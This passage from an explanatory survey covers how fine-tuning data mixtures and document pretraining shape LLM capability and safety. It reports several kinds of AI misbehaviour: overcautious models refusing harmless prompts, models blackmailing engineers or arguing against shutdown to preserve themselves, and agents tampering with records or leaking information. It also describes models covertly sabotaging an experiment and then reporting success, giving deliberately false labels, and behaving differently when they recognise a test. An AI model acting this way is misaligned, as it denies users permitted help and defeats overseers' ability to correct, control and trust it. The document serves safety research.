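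An alternative for midtraining is to keep the same model but train it for less time. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a separate copy of a model on each kind of data, then averaged the copies' parameters in different proportions. The merged models' benchmark scores predicted how the corresponding data mixtures would rank, with a rank correlation above 0.9. The final models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, matched or beat models trained on hand-tuned mixtures.

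### Fitting a formula for each source

Li and colleagues designed a method specifically for supervised fine-tuning. It runs small experiments on the model that the developer wants to train, and uses them to predict the loss on held-out examples from each source:

$$L_i(\mathbf w)\approx C_i\Big(w_iN+k_i\,(N-w_iN)^{\alpha_i}\Big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i$$

Inside the large brackets, the first term is the amount of data from source i. The second estimates how many tokens of that source the data from all the other sources is worth. E_i is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and β_i controls how quickly the rest of the loss falls. The procedure has four steps:

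1. Fine-tune the model on the same small amount of data from each source and measure the loss on every source.
2. Take one source at a time, change its amount to a third, a half, double and triple, and fine-tune again each time.
3. Fit the five constants C, k, α, β and E for each source.
4. Find the weights that give the lowest total predicted loss at the full budget N.

For three sources, this takes 13 short training runs. In the last step, a standard optimiser can find the weights that minimise the predicted total, because the total is a convex function of the weights. At that minimum, moving a token from one source to another no longer lowers the predicted total. Each source has diminishing returns, so the whole budget does not go to any one of them.

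In the 3-billion-parameter Llama experiment, β was 0.051 for general instructions, 0.044 for code and 0.043 for maths. Doubling the general instruction data therefore removes only about 3.5% of the reducible loss. With a budget of 5 million tokens, the fitted constants give a mixture of roughly 41% general instructions, 33% code and 26% maths.

The fit estimates five constants for each source from only five measurements, which leaves none to check it against. The resulting weights still did well on perplexity, the measure they were meant to improve. Li and colleagues compared them with 21 other mixtures on four models and three budgets. Average perplexity was only 0.66% higher than with the best of the 21, which the team could identify only by training on all of them.

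### Lower loss and better benchmarks

The method suggested very different weights for the Tülu 3 data. This table shows the weights for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and how much more or less often the model would see each example with the total amount of training unchanged:

| Source | Original weight | Fitted weight | Change in times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.4% | 19.3% | × 1.2 |
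| Knowledge recall | 5.8% | 16.9% | × 2.9 |
| Maths | 57.8% | 12.8% | × 0.2 |
| Code | 13.3% | 10.1% | × 0.8 |
| Precise instructions | 2.1% | 15.6% | × 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.7% | 25.3% | × 5.4 |

The fitted mixture raised the average over six benchmarks from 61.1 to 63.8, but giving every source the same number of tokens did almost as well, at 63.6. The whole improvement over the original mixture came from one code benchmark, where the score rose from 44.5 to 68.3 although the share of code data had fallen. On the other five benchmarks, the original mixture averaged 64.4 and the fitted one 62.9.

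The score for following precise instructions fell from 65.3 to 51.2 even though the weight of that source had grown more than sevenfold. Li and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to examples it saw too many times. On Orca, another instruction collection, lower perplexity was not associated with better benchmark scores.

The method gave safety data a large share, 25%, because this improved predictions of held-out safety examples, which counted as much as predictions of maths or code. A safe model doesn't necessarily need that much safety data. The safety benchmark score rose from 47.4 to 52.7, but it combined a test of judging toxic statements with TruthfulQA, and neither measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

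In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised benchmark scores directly. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 512 times, each time on 100,000 Tülu 3 examples mixed in random proportions. They then estimated how changing each proportion would affect the average score, given the difficulty, complexity and writing style of the available data. More instruction-following data consistently helped, but more knowledge data hurt when the rest of the data was difficult. The team interprets this as a conflict between recalling facts and reasoning.

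They used these estimates to choose a mixture of 800,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 62.3 on the kinds of benchmark used in the search, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. Its code score rose by 10.8 points and its safety score by 7.5, while scores for the other four skills fell slightly. On benchmarks not used in the search, equal shares scored 49.6, higher than any of the seven alternatives. The two versions of CausalMix scored 49.1 and 48.0, and the best mixture from the 512 small runs scored 46.4. Optimising a mixture can thus overfit it to the chosen benchmarks.

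### How Olmo 3 chose its instruction mixture

The Tülu 3 developers named the skills they wanted and collected or generated data for each one. The Allen Institute for AI reused much of this data for Olmo 3 Instruct and built the new mixture in four main steps.

Ettinger and colleagues first gathered prompts and answers, keeping Tülu 3's generated maths problems, adding more real user conversations, and replacing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also created about 229,000 examples of an assistant using software tools. About 29,000 of these came from real searches of the web or scientific papers. For the rest, the team took tool descriptions from existing datasets and public servers, and language models made up the users' requests and the tools' results, which let the team cover 42,600 functions.

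Next, they filtered the collection to remove examples with unclear licences, incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition or mentions of other developers' models. They ran code against tests and checked whether answers obeyed the constraints in their prompts. They also removed or reduced topics that didn't suit the model, such as requests to generate images, because this improved its behaviour in informal tests.

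To decide on the mixture, they trained a model from the earlier Olmo 2 family on a base set of 100,000 examples, then trained it again with up to 100,000 examples from one category added. The table gives some of the results:

| Training data | Average of 8 benchmarks | GSM8K | Code | Precise instructions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 29.0 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| + precise instructions | 30.7 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
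| + maths | 29.3 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| + code | 28.7 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| + real user chats | 30.9 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 |
| + safety | 27.0 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 6.8 |

Most categories helped with their own skill and hurt at least one other. Surprisingly, precise instructions improved the GSM8K score more than maths data did. Adding a category also enlarges the training set, at most doubling it, so these runs do not separate the effect of different data from the effect of more data. They also do not test how two added categories would interact.

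Safety data lowered the average more than any other category, but none of the eight benchmarks measures safety. The experiment could therefore detect harm to other skills but not any improvement in safety. In similar tests for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, adding safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9. Those tests started from a base set of long reasoning examples, and most of the gain came from AlpacaEval and precise instruction following, so the safety data may have helped by showing the model ordinary conversations.

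The team found that nearly every category improved at least one benchmark, so they kept some of each. They then removed examples that overlapped with test questions. The final set has 2.15 million examples. Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning make up 22%, chat and precise instructions 21%, code 15%, maths 13%, tool use 11% and safety 5%. The rest is mainly science, multilingual data and older language tasks. Maths made up about 45% of Tülu 3's examples, by the same estimate that put safety at 15%.

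The starting point mattered as well as the mixture. Training first on the data for Olmo 3 Think and then on the Instruct data raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8.

The choice of prompts for the preference pairs had less predictable effects. Using more code prompts, for example, made the model worse at code. The team eventually compared nine hand-designed mixtures, and the best beat near-uniform random sampling. Safety prompts make up about 10% of the final preference data, twice their share in supervised fine-tuning. Developers may also reuse a finished mixture for a new model. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Olmo Hybrid*, using the same Instruct data for a model with a different architecture.

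### What a few hundred refusals can do

Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and measured both the benefits and the drawbacks. To make these examples, they took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, such as how to break into a house, and rewrote them as instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of them refusals.

When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its responses substantially less harmful. With 2,000, no score on three standard benchmarks changed by more than 0.4 points, and the model's win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 33.0%, compared with 30.2% without safety data.

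The safety examples also made the model overcautious. The team tested it on 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, the model treated more than half of these prompts as unsafe. It would refuse far fewer ordinary requests, since the test prompts were chosen to be confusing. But the result shows that a model can keep its benchmark scores and still become less useful. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If so, adding some would be a better remedy than removing refusals.

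The effect of a 3% safety share can also vary considerably with the form of the examples. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with malicious instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on the rewritten versions.

### When safety costs capability

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a much less favourable trade-off. They fine-tuned finished chat models on safe responses to jailbreak prompts, mixed with general data from OpenOrca, LIMA or UltraChat. With all three, larger safety gains came with larger losses in general ability. The LIMA mixture produced the largest safety gain and the largest loss, and the OpenOrca mixture produced the smallest of each. LIMA has only 1,000 examples, so the amount of general data may explain part of the difference.

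The team then kept 4,000 safety examples and varied the amount of general data, taken from OpenOrca, from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. More general data preserved more ability but made the model easier to jailbreak, so no ratio gave the best result on both.

These experiments updated all of the model's parameters. The team also tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 12,000 OpenOrca examples in the mixed version:

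| Training | Successful jailbreaks | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All parameters, safety and general data | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

LoRA made the model safer than the mixed data did and preserved nearly all of its ability. The general data recovered only one of the 10.8 points lost on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. This may be because OpenOrca's answers were worse than those the chat model could already produce, so training on them itself did some damage.

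The result was more extreme for Llama 3.1 8B, whose MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3 after full training on safety data alone. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25, so the model can't simply have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless requests. With LoRA instead of full training, Llama's score was 53.5.

The team's explanation is that LoRA's changes are largely orthogonal to the directions in which the original network transforms its inputs, so they interfere little with existing skills. This limited interference also helps reconcile the two studies, because Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA for all their models. They also used at least ten general examples for every safety example, while Mou and colleagues used at most five.

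Developers can therefore add safety data with little measured loss of capability if they limit how much the training changes the model or include plenty of good general data. However, Mistral 7B's MMLU score still fell from 56.8 to 53.4 with LoRA.

### When one preference label combines several aims

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can at least see how much safety data the mixture contains. Preference data can hide the balance between aims inside each label. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. Response A gives full instructions, and response B recommends a locksmith. A rater scores A at 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and B at 2 and 4. If helpfulness has weight λ and harmlessness has weight 1 − λ, A's advantage is:

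$$3\lambda-2(1-\lambda)=5\lambda-2$$

A is the chosen response if λ is above 0.4, and B is if λ is below 0.4. The finished pair records only which response was chosen. If a developer pools data from raters who used different weights, similar pairs will have opposite labels, and training will push the model in both directions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use data that has a separate preference for each aspect of a response. They define preference divergence, a measure of how far the aspects conflict, and keep the pairs where it is most negative, which are those with the least conflict. In their experiments, training on as little as 30% of the data, selected this way, consistently beat standard training on all of it.

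This selection would probably drop the pair about the locked car. Dropping such pairs makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it also removes the examples that could teach a model what to do when being helpful might cause harm. For safety training, a developer could instead relabel the conflicting pairs under one explicit rule about which aim comes first, and put them back.

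## When safe behaviour carries over to new situations

Safety examples are worth including in a training mixture only if the model also behaves well in situations the examples don't cover. The safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, the company's most advanced in mid-2025, worked well enough for chat. But in fictional scenarios where the models acted as agents, reading email and operating software, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

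### The gap in Claude 4's safety data

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data came from ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the models' misconduct. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training on other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or the safety data might not have prepared the models for situations where they act as agents.

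They concluded that the gap in the safety data largely caused the misconduct. Misconduct declined during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model trained without the team's new data, whereas it should have increased if reinforcement learning were the cause. Improving the safety data also reduced misconduct.

The team hypothesizes that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The rate was still high under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

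*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to tools led to similar safety failures in other models that had followed the rules in text-only tests. Training on agentic examples can help. In *AgentAlign* (2025), it raised a Ministral model's refusal rate for harmful agentic requests from 0% to 79.5%, and a Qwen model's from 21.6% to 85.8%. Instructing the models to refuse harmful requests, without this training, raised the rates to only 0.6% and 44.3%. After training, the three models tested refused between 2.8% and 12.5% of harmless requests.

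Refusing a harmful request is easier to specify than good behaviour in Anthropic's scenarios, where nobody asks for anything harmful and the model has to reject a harmful plan it came up with itself.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. A judge model removed the transcripts in which the AI misbehaved, leaving about 10,000 of them, totalling 30 million tokens.

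SFT on these transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three honeypot evaluations covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's usual training worked even less well. The team thinks this reward model, like Claude itself, was bad at evaluating conduct in such situations.

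The team then generated new answers with an extra passage in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and deleted the passage before training. The most effective passage described an AI that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, argues against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans. Training on the resulting answers lowered misconduct to about 3%.

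The AI behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but its explanations differed. In one transcript written without the added passage, it spent most of its answer on ship repairs and a rival system's faults before briefly rejecting sabotage. In one written with the passage, it explained that changing performance data would falsify records, acknowledged that the comparison with the other system was unfair, and planned to object openly. The team got similar results in a partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so dataset size alone does not explain the better results.

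Removing bad actions from training data can leave other harmful patterns in place. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training on synthetic agent transcripts generated with prompts that called for harmful actions. Filtering out those actions did not remove the misalignment that the transcripts caused. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), which examines blackmail and two other traits, also reports that such filters often work surprisingly poorly.

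Training on test-like scenarios can also fix the behaviour that the test measures while leaving a wider problem that the test doesn't detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on these synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots.

### Advice for people facing dilemmas

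Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote a dataset that looked quite different from the test. In each conversation, a user has a reasonable goal but could achieve it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should go without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can respond, but an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to choose a threshold because the decision needs people who know the grid. It suggests allowing automatic responses that are easy to reverse, requiring approval for riskier ones, and speeding up approval.

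Three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bad actions removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, best added passage | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
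| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall misconduct score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger test-like sets. The audit covers many situations that resemble neither the advice nor the test-like data, so this result is better evidence of generalisation than the honeypot scores.

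### The six-step pipeline

The team produced the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't give.
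5. Generate a response with an added system-prompt passage that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to follow that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misconduct rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%, so almost all of the benefit depended on that step. Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote and revised the responses, so the improvement did not require a more capable teacher.

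The ablation also makes it harder to compare advice with test-like scenarios. Without the final rewrite, the advice data was much less effective than the best test-like data, which had no reported rewrite of this kind. The advice set was smaller too, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the rewrite may explain much of the advice data's advantage. The experiments show that advice can change a model's behaviour in agentic tasks, but not whether advice is a better format than scenarios when the answers are equally good.

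### Whether stating a reason helps

Kutasov and colleagues believe the rewritten answers work because they explain why an action is right. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this idea on a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with boxed answers and then asked it questions on other subjects.

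When trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to the new questions. The rate rose to 94.5% when every training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", and was 97.4% even when the boxed answers were excluded from the training loss. The model had apparently learned to state the rule and then follow it, and starting its response with the sentence also made it more likely to box the answer.

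A control experiment makes the explanation less certain. When the researchers replaced the rule with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", a sentence that has nothing to do with boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, still twice the rate for examples alone. The researchers have no explanation for this. Stating the rule worked best, but some of the improvement came from adding almost any sentence.

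In another experiment, a model learned to show concern for animal welfare. This concern carried over to new prompts better when the training responses explained it clearly than when they gave the same practical advice for ordinary reasons. Training a model to argue against being shut down had a similar result. The model trained on explicit arguments for its own continued operation defended it most strongly in new situations, so writing training data this way can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

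These results support the view that explanations help behaviour transfer, though boxing answers is far simpler than refusing to blackmail. A Claude answer rewritten to follow the constitution may also be clearer, more detailed or more consistent than the original. To separate these effects, researchers would need to rewrite the same answers in several versions, each improving only one of these qualities.

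### Tools the model never needs

Another Anthropic experiment used more varied reinforcement learning environments. The existing safety environments covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues made new versions with the same user messages, more varied and complex system prompts, and definitions of tools the model could call. Some system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made the harmful request acceptable.

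None of the tools was useful for the request, and every conversation included a human user, so the new environments were still very different from the honeypots. Yet when the team mixed the new environments with the original ones, misconduct on the honeypots fell noticeably faster during training. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction as substantial in its summary but as "small but significant" in its detailed results. Because the team changed the tools and system prompts together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

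One plausible explanation is that the original environments let the model learn to be careful only in chat. If every safety example is a plain conversation, a model can earn full reward this way. Tool definitions make that shortcut less reliable, much as renaming the moves in Sokoban forced a model to read its instructions.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a simple mathematical version of this problem. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with its own behaviour in each kind of situation. Policy i has weight w_i, which depends on an adjustable number η_i, and earns average reward r_i on the training prompts. Training to increase the total reward changes these numbers at the following rate:

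$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}, \qquad \frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r), \qquad \bar r=\sum_j w_j r_j$$

A policy gains if its reward is above the current average, r̄, and loses if it is below. Suppose a developer trains only on chats, gives a reward of 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad behaviour, and starts with these three policies:

| Invented policy | Starting weight | Reward in chat | Initial change in η |
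|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 0.3 | 1 | +0.06 |
| Behaves well only in chat | 0.5 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Behaves badly everywhere | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 |

Training eliminates the policy that always behaves badly, so the model looks steadily safer in chat. But the other two policies earn the same reward, and the one that began with more weight grows faster. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that this lead always widens. In the example, more chat training widens the lead of the policy that is safe only in chat over the one that is safe everywhere. Adding tasks with tools would reverse this trend if those tasks exposed the difference between the two policies, because the policies would then earn different rewards.

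They also built a language model that behaves roughly like such a mixture. They fine-tuned Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 transcripts of multiple-choice questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half of the transcripts, the model called itself Alice, answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. In the other half, it called itself Bob and did the reverse.

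Reinforcement learning on questions with label A then raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. It hadn't forgotten the answers, since the questions were identical. The result shows that a model can improve on its training tasks while failing completely under a slightly different label. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail in this way, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

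A theoretical result for RLHF also depends on coverage. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved an upper bound on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples, so four times as many examples would halve the bound. But the proof assumes a linear reward model and requires the training data to cover the relevant features, which roughly means that the examples vary in every way that affects the reward. More chats would not meet this condition if some features appeared only in agentic tasks.

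Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found that training safety classifiers on more kinds of failure together helped them detect some unseen kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of Anthropic's dialogue experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it is faster to test. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they give no figures for the comparison. Many researchers had expected reinforcement learning to generalise better, partly because of an influential experiment from 2023.

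In that experiment, from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models trained on generated instructions and tested them on AlpacaEval's more varied instructions, then on requests with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged the responses.

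The RLHF models did better than the SFT models on every test, with both familiar and new kinds of prompt. To measure generalisation separately from overall performance, Kirk and colleagues also calculated how much each model's score fell on the new prompts. The fall was about the same with both methods for news articles and AlpacaEval. The RLHF models' scores fell much less than the SFT models' only on the requests with several steps, which differed most from the training data.

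The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the RLHF models also benefited from human preference data that the SFT models never used. A third method used the preference data without reinforcement learning, by sampling 16 responses from the SFT model and picking the one the reward model scored highest. This beat RLHF at summarising but not at following instructions, so the preference data seems to account for some of RLHF's advantage. RLHF also made repeated summaries of the same post much more alike, which would be a drawback for developers using the model to generate varied training data.

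Later experiments, including the Sokoban study and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suggest that SFT can generalise badly because the prompts vary too little or training stops too soon.

For safety in particular, SFT may have the larger influence in some model families. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team used Gemini's usual SFT data to fine-tune a Gemini model that had only been pretrained. Most of the safety-related properties the team examined seemed to come from pretraining and SFT, with little contribution from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team hadn't expected this and does not claim it holds for other developers' models or future versions of Gemini.

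None of these studies makes a controlled comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning on the same safety data and then tests the models as agents. Without that evidence, a developer has little reason to expect that switching from SFT to reinforcement learning would make up for situations missing from that data. The Alice and Bob experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make such a gap worse.

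### Whether safe behaviour survives more training

Safe behaviour must also last through later training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the improvements from combining high-quality SFT data with document training persisted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks. This is a fairly favourable test, since the reinforcement learning also rewarded safe behaviour.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety with DPO, then for helpfulness alone with the same method. About 84% of the safety gain remained. The researchers had expected helpfulness training to undo far more of it, as it often had in earlier studies of chat.

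De la Fuente and Conmy got a much worse result with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its SFT data consisted of responses Claude wrote from a philosophical perspective meant to make the model care less about its own survival. Training on these responses greatly reduced how often the model chose murder or tried to copy itself elsewhere in fictional scenarios. They then fine-tuned it on its own answers to harmless, unrelated instructions. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement, although it lost much less if document training had come first. This result comes from one training run, and the models, training method and data differ from those behind the 84% result.

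The order of the data also mattered. Training on Claude's responses had lowered the Qwen model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Adding general instructions with the Qwen model's own answers restored most of this ability, and the safe behaviour remained if this data was mixed in from the start. Adding the same kind of data afterwards also restored the score but eroded the safe behaviour. Answers from another Claude model to the same general prompts did not restore the score, so the source of the answers mattered too. A developer who adds general data to protect a model's skills should therefore mix it with the safety data and test for safe behaviour again after any later training.

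### Failures in summer 2026

By 2026, the best-known tests had become too easy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models from three companies avoided the harmful action in every run of two published scenarios, one involving blackmail. Each scenario was run only a few times, but the paper reasonably concludes that harder and less public scenarios are needed.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for such scenarios with the audit tool Petri and found four kinds of failure:

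- **Sabotage.** Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment that would remove certain abilities from another model. It secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly.
- **Fraud.** A company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy up the records of a business that was closing. The model removed a line showing a $35,000 payment to the founder, though it later refused to falsify board minutes.
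- **False labels.** Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction. Many gave the wrong label after reading that the correct one would help train future models not to refuse.
- **Coaching a leaker.** Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. After its attempts to contact outsiders failed, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped write a post that would expose the problem.

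The researchers ran the three agentic scenarios 20 times per model and made 90 labelling calls to each. Selected results show how much a model's conduct depended on the situation:

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records | Leaked information itself | Gave false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74.4% |
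| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12.2% |

Eleven of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 interventions were covert. The other four models in the table always told the team what they had done. Readers can't use the table to rank the models, because the researchers refined each scenario against particular models and chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to give weight to. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out a behaviour, since a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%.

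Still, good behaviour in one situation did not reliably predict good behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the company's records, and in *AM-Bench* (2026), a later test of agentic misconduct, it behaved well and gave complete reasoning in 99.5% of scenarios. In other situations, however, it gave false labels in most of its labelling calls and interfered with the experiment in more than half of its runs.

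The labelling experiment also shows that the false labels were not simple mistakes. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance also helped, with Opus 4.8 giving the correct label 92.2% of the time. Under the original definition, it gave a false label in 16.7% of calls even when it could decline.

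Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, including both Claude models in the table. The paper's advice data covered people tempted to get around oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the Claude models did something close to this when they gave false labels. Learning ethical reasoning from such data evidently does not guarantee that a model will refuse openly when it objects to a task. Nobody has tested whether the data made this failure more or less likely.

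Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they didn't test. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other developers' models may respond differently to the same data.

Even when a model scores perfectly on a familiar test, it may do so partly because it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on Anthropic's original scenario, but Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

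## Teaching values through documents before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples cannot cover every situation a model will face, so its behaviour in other situations depends partly on what it learned earlier. In document training, developers try to change that earlier learning by training a base model on ordinary-looking texts, such as articles, memos and stories, that describe how an AI system behaves and why. In 2026, several teams reported that this training improved behaviour in situations far from the training data, but OpenAI found almost no benefit outside tests that resembled its documents.

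### What a model expects of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4's blackmail came partly from science fiction, and think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of effect self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model pretrained on text about AI systems that misbehave acts as the text describes when a prompt casts it as an AI.

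One version of the idea, which Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, build on, is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training selects among them. The probability of action a in situation s is then an average over the characters k:

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_k p(k\mid s)\;p(a\mid k,s)$$

Suppose a model can play only two AI characters, one that would commit blackmail 80% of the time and one that never would. If both are equally likely, the model commits blackmail 40% of the time. Documents that reduce the first character's probability to 10% would lower the rate to 8%. Fine-tuning on chats could make the same change only in chats, because each character's probability depends on the situation.

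### From a statement of values to training documents

The recipes differ between teams but usually follow these steps:

1. Write a statement of the values or traits that the model should have, such as a constitution, and divide it into parts.
2. Plan documents about each part, varying their type, subject and audience.
3. Have a language model write each document, then criticise and rewrite it.
4. Train the base model on the documents, usually mixed with ordinary pretraining text.
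5. Fine-tune the model on chats as usual.

Step 4 uses the same loss as SFT, but computes it over every token because a document has no separate instruction. A story can therefore train the model on a character's situation, thoughts and reasons as well as on what the character says.

Making synthetic documents varied takes planning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, paired each of 36 subject areas with each of 68 document types, from logbooks to press releases, to get 2,448 combinations. Even so, a model can generate repetitive documents. A team training Gemini 3 Flash found that many of its early documents had the same plot, in which a character criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right. According to Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a corpus in which every situation calls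 for a trait can also teach a model to show that trait all the time. The team had better results with a statement of values that explained when something else should take priority over a trait.

### Pretraining on good and bad examples of AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained the baseline on 550 billion tokens of ordinary data. For a second model, they filtered out most text about AI. They trained two more models on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

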